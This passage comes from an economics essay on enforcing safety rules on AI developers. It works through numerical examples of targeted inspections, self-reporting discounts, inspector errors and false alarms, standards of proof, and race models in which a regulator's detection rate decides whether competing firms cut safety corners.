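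Over time, such a firm spends about 31 per cent of periods in the strict group, and the regulator inspects it in about 29 per cent of all periods. If the regulator instead inspected it with a constant probability of 29 per cent and always charged the full fine of 300, the expected fine would be less than half the cost of complying, and the firm would never comply.

Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students, who earned more money for choosing well between complying and violating. With the numbers in the table, the model predicts that everyone in the strict group complies and nobody in the lenient group does. The actual compliance rates were 63 per cent and 11 per cent. People responded in the predicted direction, but less sharply, so a regulator that relied on the exact threshold would have seen less compliance in the strict group than it expected.

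Evidence from real firms is harder to interpret because researchers rarely know whether uninspected firms complied. Cason and Gangadharan cite two studies. In one, regulators inspected American pulp and paper mills more often for one or two quarters after catching them in violation. In the other, inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites slightly deterred later violations. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated a larger benefit. They modelled American industrial plants under air pollution rules that impose higher fines and closer scrutiny on repeat offenders, and estimated that ending this escalation while keeping fines constant would raise pollution damage by 164 per cent. This figure comes from simulating an untried policy, so it depends on how well the model describes the plants' decisions to invest in cleaner equipment.

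Harrington's scheme would not help a regulator that wants every firm to comply all the time. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, shows that a firm complies in the lenient group only if the expected fine there at least equals its cost of complying. A firm that always complies bears the same cost in either group, so it has no reason to fear a transfer. Full compliance therefore takes as much inspection as it would with a single group.

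Friesen finds a cheaper scheme for a regulator that will accept partial compliance. The regulator moves firms into the strict group at random, lets them out only when an inspection finds them complying, and never inspects the lenient group. But the scheme cannot achieve high rates of compliance or work on firms with high compliance costs, and every firm in the lenient group violates the rule. That makes it a poor fit for a rule about testing dangerous models, though it might suit one about filing reports on time.

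Past records also become less useful if inspectors make mistakes. A regulator can deter violations more strongly by adding a third group for habitual offenders, which firms can never leave. But Cason and Gangadharan point out that if inspectors sometimes wrongly find violations at compliant firms, every firm eventually ends up in that group.

*Regulatory Dealing* gives a different explanation of the paradox from Harrington's. In its model, the regulator tolerates violations in some areas in exchange for better compliance in others. If regulators do this, one that began to punish every violation could lose some of the compliance it now gets.

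### Firms that report themselves

A regulator can also get violators to identify themselves by offering a smaller sanction to those that do. Suppose it keeps detection at 33 per cent, slightly above the 30 per cent needed to deter the 20 high-gain firms. A violator that stays quiet expects to lose $6.6 million, so it will report the violation if it can pay $6.4 million instead. The high-gain firms still comply, since a violation would earn them only $6 million. The regulator learns of violations it would mostly have missed, such as a test skipped by mistake, and can concentrate its inspections on firms that have reported nothing.

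The size of the discount matters. Halving the sanction to $10 million would persuade nobody to report, because staying quiet costs only $6.6 million on average. Cutting it to $4 million would persuade every violator to report, but the 20 high-gain firms would start violating, because they would gain $6 million and pay only $4 million. The reduced sanction therefore has to be between $6 million and $6.6 million, and to set it there the regulator has to know the detection probability and the firms' gains fairly accurately.

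If detection is too low to deter violations, discounting penalties can make matters worse. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct*, show that reducing penalties for companies that report themselves, or that have compliance programmes, can increase harm by making misconduct more profitable. A regulator should therefore be cautious about offering discounts until it can catch a reasonable share of the firms that don't report their violations.

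### Too few inspectors for everyone

Inspecting some firms more than others can be worthwhile even if all the firms are alike. Lando and Shavell (2002), in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, imagine taxpayers who can each gain $100 by making a false claim, and who pay a $1,000 penalty if caught. The tax authority can audit only 6 per cent of them. If it spreads the audits evenly, the expected penalty is $60 and everyone cheats. If it announces that it will audit 12 per cent of the half whose names begin with A to M, and nobody else, the expected penalty for that half is $120 and they stop cheating, while the other half continue to cheat.

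The same could happen with the 20 high-gain firms. If the regulator had only $3 million to spend on them, inspecting all 20 at a rate of 15 per cent would deter none. It could instead inspect ten at 30 per cent, which would deter those ten and save society $20 million.

Lando and Shavell prove that the regulator never needs more than two inspection rates for identical firms. If its budget is small enough, one of the rates should be zero. Using two rates works only if the regulator announces which firms it will inspect more, since firms that don't know will all assume the average rate. It also fails if firms can easily switch groups.

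The budget must be fixed too. If the regulator can hire more inspectors at a constant cost, the same inspection rate is best for both halves. In the example, deterring another high-gain firm costs $300,000 and saves society $2 million, so the regulator should ask for another $3 million and inspect all 20 firms at 30 per cent. If it doesn't get the money, it should concentrate on ten firms.

A single inspection rate also affects firms differently, because some have more to lose when caught. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that, under fairly general conditions, the best single rate deters every firm that would lose more than a certain amount and does not deter the rest. Suppose that 100 firms would each gain $6 million from a violation that does $8 million of harm, and that sanctions would cost them from $10 million to $100 million, evenly spread, because some have few assets. The best single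 rate is then about 36.5 per cent, which deters every firm that would lose more than $16.4 million and leaves about seven that violate. Deterring those seven as well would require a rate of 60 per cent, which would cost $23.5 million more and save society only about $14 million.

The undeterred firms are those with the least to lose, and they are not necessarily the least dangerous. A start-up with few assets might have a very capable model. If the regulator can see firms' assets, it can do much better by inspecting poorer firms more often than by inspecting every firm at the same rate. Raising the inspection rate from 36.5 to 60 per cent for only the seven poorest firms would cost about $1.7 million more and would save the same $14 million.

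### Predicting who will violate

Regulators increasingly use data to predict where they will find violations, but the data usually come from places they have already inspected. *FairSense* (2025) describes how this can go wrong in policing. A brief rise in crime, or a mistaken prediction, leads a police department to send more officers to an area. With more officers there, the police discover more crime, and the software then predicts more crime in the same area.

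The same could happen with AI developers. Suppose two groups of ten developers break the rules equally often. In the first year, inspectors happen to find two violations in one group and one in the other. If the regulator then sends all its inspectors to the first group, they will keep finding violations there, and the second group's count will stay at one. After five years, the first group will seem much worse in the data.

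*Predictive Enforcement* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2024) shows that ignoring this problem can lead to too much policing of areas with a history of crime. In some cases the predictions do no better than using no data at all. The remedy is to use inspections partly to learn. A regulator could reserve some inspections for firms that its data suggest are safe, to find out whether they are. The paper finds that taking account of learning when using data also deters more offences, so these inspections could improve deterrence as well as inform the regulator.

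Prediction can work well if the data are good. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning on the results of the inspection lottery run by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting those workplaces, and nearly as many by inspecting the workplaces predicted to have the most injuries.

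Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) estimate in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* that if OSHA had chosen differently which workplaces to inspect, up to 16,000 fewer workers would have been injured over the decade they studied, a gain worth nearly $1 billion, with no increase in the inspection budget. OSHA usually gives priority to workplaces with many past injuries, but some of these may have become safer since, and a dangerous workplace may not improve after an inspection. The estimates are for a policy that OSHA did not use, and employers might have behaved differently if they had known how OSHA was choosing.

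A regulator of AI developers could not copy this method directly, because the study drew on tens of thousands of workplaces and there are far too few leading AI developers to train a prediction model on. Officials would have to rely more on their own judgement, which worked well for the Indian environmental regulator in Duflo and colleagues' experiment. They can still ask which developer would change its conduct most after an inspection, rather than which has the worst record.

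### Which harms to look for

The regulator must also decide what to look for within a firm, and the firm may respond by neglecting whatever the regulator examines least. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, prove that looking hardest for the greatest harms is not always best. Their auditor works with statistics about the harm an AI system does to different groups of people, such as how often it wrongly rejects them. An audit service adds random noise to the statistics to protect the people in the data. The auditor divides a fixed "privacy budget" among the statistics, and the larger a statistic's share, the less noise it contains. The developer sees this division and puts more effort into reducing the harms that the auditor can see clearly.

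In the counterexample, two harms are equally large and equally important, so dividing the budget in proportion to harm gives each one unit. But the statistic for the first harm becomes accurate faster as its budget grows. With one unit each, the first statistic scores 0.86 out of 1 for informativeness and the second scores 0.63. Moving a little budget from the first to the second would then improve the second more than it worsens the first, so the auditor should move some.

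In this example, moving a fifth of a unit lowers Burnat and Davidson's measure of poorly observed harm by only about 0.4 per cent. They claim only that such cases exist, not that regulators should generally ignore the size of the harm. In their simulations, the gains were larger when some harms mattered more than others. In those cases, allowing for the developer's response lowered the measure by 13 to 20 per cent compared with dividing the budget in proportion to how much each harm mattered. They have not tested whether real developers respond to audits in this way.

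Ebrahimi and Franceschetti reach a similar conclusion about dividing checks among different ways of cheating. The next check should go where it deters the group of cheats most worth deterring, which may not be where the most serious cheating is possible. Dividing the checks is harder when people can switch from one way of cheating to another, because the auditor has to make all of them unprofitable at once. With a fixed budget and many overlapping ways to cheat, finding the best division is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The problem is manageable if the auditor can buy more checks at a constant price or if there are only a few ways to cheat.

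### Developers who disagree about the risk

All these methods require the regulator to learn something about each firm, but it may never learn what a developer really believes about the dangers of its own system. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, ask what a regulator should do if developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and keep their beliefs private. In their model, a developer can release a system to everyone or test it first on a limited number of users, which may reveal how harmful it is.

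If everyone agreed about the risk, the regulator could charge developers for whatever harm their systems caused others. But suppose a release would bring $10 million of benefits, and society expects it to do $15 million of harm while the developer expects only $4 million. The developer would release the system because it expects to pay only $4 million, even though society expects the harm to exceed the benefits.

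The regulator could instead charge developers for expected harm, before anyone knows the result. This can work at the final release, since the regulator can tax away all the revenue from a system it considers harmful. It works less well for trials. An optimistic developer thinks its trial will probably go well and lead to a profitable release, so it wants to try the system on more people than is best for society. The tax that would correct this depends on how optimistic the developer is, but if asked, the developer has a reason to understate its optimism to lower its tax. A tax based on the average developer's beliefs leaves the most optimistic developers running trials that are too large and the least optimistic running trials that are too small.

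Guerreiro and colleagues show that direct control of trials and releases avoids the problem. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the system or must run a trial, and sets the maximum number of users. It requires a trial only if the harm from the system is uncertain enough. After seeing the results, it either approves the release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society, so each runs the largest trial it can, and the regulator does not need to know what any of them believes. Financial regulators already do something similar. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test new products on limited groups of customers in 2015, and more than 50 other regulators have followed.

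The policy depends on the regulator being able to reverse a release. That is impossible if a developer has published its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone may have copied them. The analysis also assumes that everyone can see the results of the trial. In practice, the developer would often run the trial and report the results itself, so the regulator would have to spend part of its inspection budget checking them.

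## What inspection costs firms that comply

Real inspectors will miss some violations, as they do in the examples so far, but they will also report some that didn't happen, which the examples leave out. A model may do badly on a test by chance, or an inspector may misread a developer's records. These false alarms hurt the firms wrongly accused and weaken deterrence, because a firm that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply.

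### The compliance condition with mistakes

Let q be the chance that the regulator sanctions a firm that complied. A firm that violates the rules gains G and expects to lose pF, while a firm that complies expects to lose qF. The firm therefore complies if

(p − q) × F ≥ G.

Polinsky and Shavell show that if the regulator inspects a firm with probability i, misses a violation with probability a, and wrongly finds one with probability b, the condition for deterrence becomes (1 − a − b) × i × F ≥ G. Raising a by one percentage point therefore weakens deterrence as much as raising b by one percentage point.

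In the earlier example, 80 of 100 firms would gain $2 million from a violation and 20 would gain $6 million. If inspectors visit 40 per cent of firms, find three violations in four, and wrongly fault 7.5 per cent of the compliant firms they visit, then a violator's chance of being sanctioned, p, is 30 per cent and a compliant firm's chance, q, is 3 per cent. With a $20 million sanction, a high-gain firm expects to lose $6 million if it violates and $600,000 if it complies. The $5.4 million difference is less than its $6 million gain, so it violates. To deter it, the regulator has to visit about 44 per cent of firms, which raises p to 33.3 per cent. Deterring the low-gain firms requires a p of 11.1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if inspectors never faulted compliant firms.

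At 33.3 per cent detection, every firm complies, so all of the roughly 3.3 firms the regulator sanctions each year are innocent. At 11.1 per cent, with 20 firms violating, it would sanction about 2.2 violators and 0.9 compliant firms a year, so seven sanctions in ten would be correct. The inspectors are equally accurate in both cases, so the share of sanctions that are mistaken is a poor guide to how well they work. If the regulator raised detection to 50 per cent, it would wrongly sanction five firms a year and spend another $17 million without preventing any more violations.

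Mistakes can also make full deterrence too expensive. Polinsky and Shavell point out that mistakes may raise or lower the best detection probability, since the regulator needs more inspections for the same deterrence but gets less from each one. With false alarms at a tenth of the detection rate, the high-gain firms are still worth deterring. If false alarms ran at half the detection rate, deterring the high-gain firms would require 60 per cent detection, and deterring the others would require 20 per cent. Raising detection from 20 to 60 per cent would cost $40 million, as much as deterring the high-gain firms would save.

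These figures assume that false alarms rise in step with detection, as they would if the regulator simply made more visits. A regulator that raised p by training its inspectors better might also lower q.

Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objects that some mistakes do not weaken deterrence. Someone who commits a crime can still be wrongly convicted of another person's, so mistakes about identity threaten the guilty as well as the innocent. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, reply that this holds only in very limited circumstances. They are concerned with mistakes about the act, such as taking a wise investment for insider trading. AI inspections seem more likely to produce mistakes about the act than about identity. A regulator might occasionally trace a cyberattack to the wrong company's model, but an inspector who visits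 a developer knows whose tests are in question and is more likely to misjudge whether the developer ran them properly.

False alarms may even weaken deterrence more than missed violations do. Nicita and Rizzolli (2013), in *In Dubio Pro Reo*, find that the two errors no longer weaken deterrence equally when people dislike risk or feel losses more than gains, and that wrongful convictions then tend to weaken it more. It isn't clear how far this applies to large companies.

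### Leaving the market

A fine only transfers money, so the larger losses from false alarms come from orders to withdraw safe models and from what firms do to avoid wrongful sanctions.

Compliant firms can avoid false alarms by staying out of the market. At 33.3 per cent detection, a compliant firm expects to lose about $670,000 a year to false alarms, so a developer whose product would otherwise earn $500,000 a year will drop it, even if customers would have valued it at several million. Others may delay a release until they are surer of passing inspection. Kaplow (2011), in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, calls this chilling and treats it as a harm that the regulator should weigh against better deterrence.

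However, discouraging compliant firms somewhat may be useful. Polinsky and Shavell note that a firm that meets a safety standard usually still does some harm and pays nothing for it, so it tends to do too much of the activity. If a compliant developer still does $1 million of expected harm a year, losing $670,000 to false alarms works like a tax it should have been paying anyway. But if it does almost no harm, the loss drives out worthwhile products.

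The economist Ivan Png proposed in 1986 to correct both problems with a higher fine and a subsidy. If the regulator can't raise detection above 30 per cent, it can restore deterrence by raising the fine to $22.2 million, since 27 per cent of that is $6 million. A compliant firm then expects to lose about $670,000 a year to false alarms, so the regulator pays every firm in the market that amount. Because violators receive it too, the subsidy doesn't change the choice between violating and complying, but it stops false alarms from driving firms out. When everyone complies, the subsidies cost about $67 million a year, and the three wrongful fines bring in the same amount.

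Under Png's scheme, the regulator doesn't need to know which of its sanctions were mistaken, but it does need to know how often it makes mistakes. The scheme might also attract companies that exist only to collect the payment. A regulator that later discovers some of its mistakes could instead compensate the firms it wrongly sanctioned. If it discovered and fully repaid half of its false alarms, a detection rate of 31.6 per cent would be enough in the example, because complying would cost firms less. In *Reducing False Guilty Pleas and Wrongful Convictions through Exoneree Compensation*, Mungan and Klick (2016) argue that criminal courts, too, could compensate the wrongly convicted without losing deterrence.

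Png assumes that all firms are alike. Chakraborty and McAfee, in *Let the Punishment Fit the Crime*, look for a single schedule of penalties and subsidies that would lead many different kinds of people to behave well when the authorities observe their behaviour only with error. Such a schedule exists, at least approximately, if the authorities can use the evidence to distinguish any two patterns of behaviour that differ in expected harm. If careless developers' models pass a test exactly as often as careful developers' models, no set of penalties based on that test can induce care, and the regulator needs a better test.

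### Taking too much precaution

Firms that stay in the market may spend more on safety than it is worth, especially if the rules are vague. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, studied standards such as "reasonable" care, where a firm can only guess what a court will require. This uncertainty encourages a firm to take less care because it might get away with taking too little, but also to take more because any extra care lowers its chance of being found at fault.

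Take the developer whose accident would do $16 million of harm, and suppose that spending x million dollars reduces the chance of an accident to 1/(1 + x). It should spend $3 million. Suppose it is certain to be inspected, but the inspector may require anything from $2 million to $4 million, with every amount equally likely. If it falls short, it pays the full expected harm from its system. Spending $3 million leaves a 50 per cent chance of paying another $4 million, for a total expected cost of $5 million. Spending $4 million guarantees that it passes, so the developer spends a third more than it should, even though the inspector's mistakes are as likely to be lenient as strict.

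How much the developer spends depends on the penalty schedule. If it pays only for the extra harm caused by falling short of what the inspector required, a small shortfall costs it almost nothing, and it spends only about $2.5 million. Calfee and Craswell work out the penalty for a slight violation that balances the incentives to spend too much and too little. In this example, the developer should pay $1 million for any shortfall, however small, plus the cost of the extra harm, and it will then spend exactly $3 million.

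Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, explains that this work predicts too much care because firms choose how much care to take, while the compliance condition predicts too little because firms choose only whether to comply. Schwartz also reports an objection from Kahan and Grady, two legal scholars who believe courts usually hold people liable only for harm that the missing care would have prevented. In Kahan's example, a cricket ground should have a ten-foot fence, but the courts mistakenly require eleven feet. An owner who builds ten feet pays only for harm from balls that pass between ten and eleven feet. Those payments are less than the cost of the extra foot of fence, so the owner builds the fence ten feet high.

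The objection is weaker against a safety regulator that fines firms for missing the standard itself, whether or not the missing precaution would have prevented any harm. Nobody seems to know how large the problem is in practice. Schwartz found no good evidence on how often legal errors happen or how much they change people's conduct.

### Spending on proof

Firms can also protect themselves against false alarms by spending on evidence of compliance, though this spending makes no model safer. A compliant firm would pay up to about $670,000 a year for records that made a false alarm impossible. If all 100 firms spent that much, the total would be $67 million a year, twice the cost of the inspections.

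Some of this spending helps the regulator. Records that only a compliant firm could produce lower q, the chance of a false alarm, without changing p, the chance of catching a violator, so the regulator can inspect less. But if any firm could produce the records, they protect violators too. If a polished compliance file halved both p and q, the regulator would have to inspect twice as often to get the same deterrence. It should therefore ask for evidence that is hard to fake, such as the raw output of a test.

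### The best intensity when inspectors make mistakes

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that more auditing helps only up to a point when audits produce false alarms. In this version of their lending model, some applicants are qualified and apply honestly, and the rest can get a loan only by cheating. The lender wrongly flags honest applicants at a fixed fraction of the rate at which it catches cheats.

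In their Proposition 9.1, the lender treats the most people correctly at exactly the detection rate that makes cheating unprofitable, provided this is better than not auditing at all. At lower rates, cheats apply. At higher rates, no cheats are left to deter, and the lender only wrongly flags more applicants. At a much higher rate, honest people stop applying too. The rate that just deters cheating also maximizes social welfare, under a similar condition, when welfare includes the harm of false accusations.

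The result needs two adjustments for a safety regulator. People in the model who give up cheating don't apply, so they run no risk of a false alarm, but a developer that stops violating still runs that risk. False alarms therefore raise the threshold only for developers. The cheats in the model also all face the same costs, so welfare has only one peak. With the 80 low-gain and 20 high-gain firms, welfare peaks at both 11.1 and 33.3 per cent detection and falls in between.

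One of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's simulations has 200,000 potential applicants to a lender, who differ from one another and half of whom are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, being caught is worth −5, and cheating lowers a person's payoff by between 0.05 and 0.8. The lender flags honest applicants at 22 per cent of the rate at which it detects cheats, and honest people have alternatives worth up to 0.9. With these settings, the last cheats give up at a detection rate of about 16 per cent, where accuracy is also highest. But honest people start to stay away at about 8 per cent, and by 16 per cent about one in eight is staying away.

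Proposition G.1 compares frequent checks with severe penalties as ways to achieve a given level of deterrence. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that doubling the penalty more than doubles the harm to a wrongly accused person. A body that ignores this harm chooses the highest penalty it can and as few checks as possible, but society would do better with more checks and a lower penalty. In another simulation, with 120,000 people and false alarms at 16 per cent of the detection rate, a caught cheat can lose at most 8. Their formula gives the best loss for society as about 4.8 with 18 per cent detection, while a body that ignored false accusations would choose 8 with 11 per cent.

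This weakens the earlier case for high fines and rare inspections. Suppose that wrongly imposing a $20 million sanction on one of the 100 firms does $10 million of damage, and that doubling the sanction quadruples the damage. With a $20 million sanction, full deterrence costs $33 million in inspections and $33 million in damage from false alarms. With a $40 million sanction, the regulator needs only 16.7 per cent detection, so inspections cost $17 million, but the damage from false alarms rises to $67 million. If doubling the sanction only doubled the damage to each firm, the total damage from false alarms would stay at $33 million, and the higher sanction would still be better because it requires fewer inspections. Polinsky and Shavell reach a similar conclusion for people who dislike risk. Those who obey the law often far outnumber those who break it, so sparing them the risk of a ruinous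 mistake can justify a much lower fine.

If the penalty is fixed, a body that does not take false accusations into account may inspect too much. In a third simulation, with 12,000 people and a false-alarm rate of up to 85 per cent of the detection rate, the best detection rate was about 80 per cent for the lender and about 75 per cent for society. A safety agency might make the same mistake if the public blamed it for accidents but not for useful products that never appeared.

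All these results assume that everyone knows the audit rate, that each person faces the lender only once, and that nobody can appeal. The last assumption is especially important, because appeals exist to correct false alarms.

### Reducing false alarms

A regulator can demand stronger proof before it sanctions anyone. Suppose a stricter standard reduces the share of violations that inspectors establish at the firms they visit from 75 to 65 per cent, and the share of compliant firms they wrongly fault from 7.5 to 2 per cent. The gap between the two rates falls from 67.5 to 63 points, so the regulator has to visit about 48 per cent of firms instead of 44 per cent, which costs an extra $2.4 million. False alarms fall from 3.3 a year to about one. The stricter standard is therefore worthwhile if each false alarm does more than about $1 million of real damage.

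If only deterrence mattered, the best standard of proof would be the one with the widest gap, as Kaplow shows, and the regulator should keep the looser standard. Allowing for chilling changes the answer. Kaplow also finds that the best rule can be very different from the familiar one, which asks whether a violation is more likely than not. In the example, when every firm complies, no accused firm is guilty, so a tribunal using that rule would acquit them all if it knew this. Firms would soon learn that they could violate the rules safely.

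A second review may work better, because it adds information and is needed only when an inspector reports a violation. Suppose a reviewer clears 80 per cent of the firms that inspectors wrongly faulted and mistakenly clears 5 per cent of real violators. The gap then widens to nearly 70 points, so the regulator can visit slightly fewer firms, and false alarms fall to about two every three years. The reviewer has only about three cases a year, so a backlog is unlikely unless violations become common. But the reviewer must be able to see what the inspector got wrong, so the review will achieve very little if both rely on the same faulty test.

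Lighter sanctions for a first offence are riskier. If the first finding brought only a warning, every firm could violate the rules without penalty until it got one, and then start complying. Halving all sanctions would not help, because the regulator would have to double detection to deter violations as well as before, and would then wrongly sanction twice as many firms. Calfee and Craswell's analysis suggests that it is better to reserve the lighter sanction for firms that narrowly miss a vague standard.

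Clearer rules reduce the need for leniency. If the developer with the $16 million accident knew that the inspector would require between $2.9 million and $3.1 million of precautions, it would spend $3.1 million instead of $4 million. Regulators can provide some of this clarity by publishing guidance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that regulators' enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm that followed guidance will only have to fix the failure going forward. It also argues that regulators find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures, since no system of governance can prevent every one. Unlike with a free first violation, a firm must take the precautions in the guidance to get this protection. However, it may take only those precautions, even when it knows of a danger that the guidance does not mention.

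### Missed catastrophes

Whether the extra inspections are worth a few wrongful fines depends on what those inspections prevent. Someone worried about advanced AI might argue that preventing a catastrophe would justify the fines.

Raising detection from 11.1 to 33.3 per cent deters the 20 high-gain firms, but it costs $22 million in inspections and adds about 2.4 false alarms a year. If each violation does $8 million of harm, deterring the 20 firms saves $40 million, so the increase is worthwhile only if each false alarm does less than about $7 million of damage. If each violation does $500 million of harm, the increase is worthwhile unless each false alarm does more than $4 billion of damage. The reply is therefore right for very dangerous systems, up to the deterrence threshold.

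Above a detection rate of 33.3 per cent, the reply can succeed only if, as before, some firm ignores the threat of a sanction and inspectors can stop it in time. Suppose one of the 100 firms is like this, and each false alarm does $20 million of damage. Raising detection by another percentage point costs $1 million in inspections and adds an average of a tenth of a false alarm, or $2 million of damage. This $3 million buys a 1 per cent chance of stopping the violation, so it is worthwhile if the violation would do more than $300 million of harm. If there is only a one in ten chance that such a firm exists, the harm has to exceed $3 billion.

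The second review described above would lower the $300 million figure to about $150 million, because each extra inspection would harm fewer compliant firms. A regulator that fears a catastrophe therefore has more reason than most regulators to invest in accurate inspections, since it can then inspect more before the harm from false alarms outweighs the benefit.

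## Racing firms and the restraint of acceptable risks

The 100 firms in the earlier examples each had a fixed gain from breaking the rules. But AI developers race one another to release products, so what a firm gains by skipping a test depends on whether its rivals skip it too. Some of the risks developers take may also be worth taking, because people benefit sooner when a product is released sooner. Researchers use models of AI races to work out when a regulator should step in and when doing so would only delay useful work.

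### How the race works

Han and colleagues set out the basic model in *To regulate or not*. Two firms compete for a prize B, such as dominance of a new market. A firm that takes every safety precaution needs W rounds of development to finish. A firm that takes none works s times as fast, so it needs W/s rounds, but it runs a risk r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The first to finish takes the whole prize, and firms that finish together share it.

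Firms also earn a little from products they sell during the race, and safe firms spend a little on precautions. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses a prize of 10,000 over 100 rounds, or 100 per round, compared with 4 per round from sales and 1 per round for precautions. With a prize this large and this close, the small sums hardly matter, and precautions hurt a firm mainly by slowing it down.

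Suppose that skipping precautions makes a firm 1.5 times as fast and brings a 60 per cent risk of disaster. An unsafe firm finishes in 67 rounds, so the prize is worth 150 for each round it works, and the firm has a 40 per cent chance of keeping it. If we ignore the small sums, the average payoffs per round are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe firm earns | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe firm earns | 60 | 30 |

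Two firms that both take safety precautions would earn 50 each. Either could earn 60 by skipping them, and the other would then earn nothing unless it skipped them too. Both therefore skip them and earn 30 each. A firm's gain from cutting corners, G, is 10 if its rival is safe and 30 if its rival is unsafe, so an expected sanction large enough to keep a safe industry safe may be much too small to reform an unsafe one.

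A firm can't protect itself by starting out safe and cutting corners only after its rival does. By then the rival is ahead, and the firm won't catch up in a short race.

### Three levels of risk

In the model, a population of firms race in pairs. From time to time a firm compares its earnings with another's, and the more the other earns, the more likely the firm is to copy it. Firms also occasionally choose their conduct at random. In a large population, whichever conduct earns more when half the firms are safe and half are unsafe tends to take over.

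If we measure payoffs in units of B/W, the prize per round of safe development, a safe firm gets 1/2 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one. An unsafe firm gets (1 − r)s against a safe rival and (1 − r)s/2 against an unsafe one. Safe conduct therefore takes over if

1/2 + 0 > (1 − r)s + (1 − r)s/2, which means r > 1 − 1/(3s).

Society in this model consists only of the firms. It is better off with two safe firms than with two unsafe ones if

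1/2 > (1 − r)s/2, which means r > 1 − 1/s.

The two conditions divide the possible races into three regions.

| Region | Risk if s = 1.5 | Risk if s = 4 | Society prefers | Firms settle on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | below 33% | below 75% | unsafe development | unsafe development |
| Dilemma zone | 33% to 78% | 75% to 92% | safe development | unsafe development |
| High risk | above 78% | above 92% | safe development | safe development |

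(Bova and colleagues print both inequalities the other way round, apparently by mistake, since they too treat high risk as the case for safety.)

Regulation is needed only in the dilemma zone. Above it, firms fear losing the prize enough to take precautions anyway, while enforcing precautions below it would make firms worse off.

The dilemma zone grows with the number of firms in each race. Han and colleagues show that with N firms, its upper edge is 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. When s = 1.5, the upper edge rises from 78 per cent with two firms to 94 per cent with five, while the lower edge stays at 33 per cent. The more firms there are, the more likely it is that at least one will cut corners and win, so caution is less often in a firm's interest.

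In part of the zone, firms would stay safe if they all started out safe. At a risk of 70 per cent and s = 1.5, an unsafe firm earns 45 against a safe rival, less than the 50 it would earn by being safe. Safe firms do better as long as fewer than about 18 per cent of firms are unsafe. A regulator that got every firm to comply could then inspect less for a while, provided it noticed when violations began to spread. This wouldn't work at a risk of 60 per cent, because a single unsafe firm in a safe industry would earn more than its rivals.

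### What an earlier finish is worth

The low-risk region exists only because the model measures payoffs per round. When two unsafe firms finish in two-thirds of the time, the prize is worth 50 per cent more per round. This measure makes sense for a firm that can start another equally valuable race as soon as it finishes the first, but less sense for a single invention. Suppose a developer could release a medical AI system in two years instead of three. If society discounts future benefits by 5 per cent a year, the earlier release makes the system about 5 per cent more valuable. That would justify about a 5 per cent risk of losing the system, whereas the model's per-round payoffs would justify a 33 per cent risk. If an earlier finish were worth nothing, society would prefer safety at any level of risk.

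A regulator worried about overregulation should therefore ask how much anyone gains from having a particular system sooner. That gain could be very different for a cure than for a slightly better chatbot.

When the prize is far off, firms care more about what they earn from sales each round and less about speed. Han and colleagues find that firms can then take too few risks rather than too many. Suppose, as they do, that sales bring in 4 per round and precautions cost 1. Suppose also that somebody exposes an unsafe firm half the time, and that customers then abandon its product for the round. If s is 1.5 and the risk of disaster is 20 per cent, a firm does better by being safe whatever its rival does. But two unsafe firms would average 1.2 each per round, while two safe firms earn 1, so less monitoring would leave these firms better off.

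### Adding an inspector

Bova and colleagues add an inspector who catches an unsafe firm with probability p and slows it to a fraction φ of a safe firm's speed. If φ is 0.5, the caught firm has a one in three chance of beating a safe rival. If φ is 0, it is out of the race. The sanction F is the ground the firm loses in the race, and it grows with the prize. A fine with a fixed cap would matter less as the prize grew.

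One payoff in their published table seems to lack the factor s. With s restored, and if two firms that both get caught both lose the prize, firms choose safety when r > 1 − T/s, where

T = [1/2 + p(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)] / [3/2 − p − p²/2].

Without inspection, T is 1/3, which gives the upper edge of the dilemma zone. Society's threshold corresponds to T = 1. The table shows the risk above which firms choose safety when φ is 0.5.

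| Detection probability | Firms choose safety above, if s = 1.5 | Firms choose safety above, if s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 92% |
| 30% | 65% | 87% |
| 60% | 35% | 76% |
| 70% | 12% | 67% |
| 80% | any risk | 50% |
| *Society prefers safety above* | *33%* | *75%* |

At a detection probability of about 61 per cent, firms choose safety exactly when society prefers it, whatever the value of s. Bova and colleagues report a similar figure of around 0.6. The best probability would be about 73 per cent if a caught firm only had to slow down to the safe speed, and about 45 per cent if it had to leave the race. As with fines, a harsher sanction can replace some of the inspections. Bova and colleagues prefer half speed because they doubt that governments could shut a powerful company out of a market. They note that Microsoft still operates in the markets where it faced antitrust action.

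Above 61 per cent detection, the inspector begins to deter firms from taking risks that society would accept. Suppose s is 1.5 and the risk is 20 per cent. Two unsafe firms would earn 60 each per round, and two safe firms would earn 50 each. At 70 per cent detection, firms settle on safety, and each earns 10 less per round than if both were unsafe.

At 60 per cent detection, the same firms do even worse. The inspector often catches them but doesn't deter them, and their average earnings fall from 60 to about 38. Earnings fall because slowing a firm down destroys value, whereas a fine would only transfer money. The model exaggerates the loss, since nobody gets the prize if both firms are caught, but the problem is real for any regulator that sanctions firms by delaying or withdrawing their products. Such a regulator may do less damage by ignoring a low-risk violation it can't deter.

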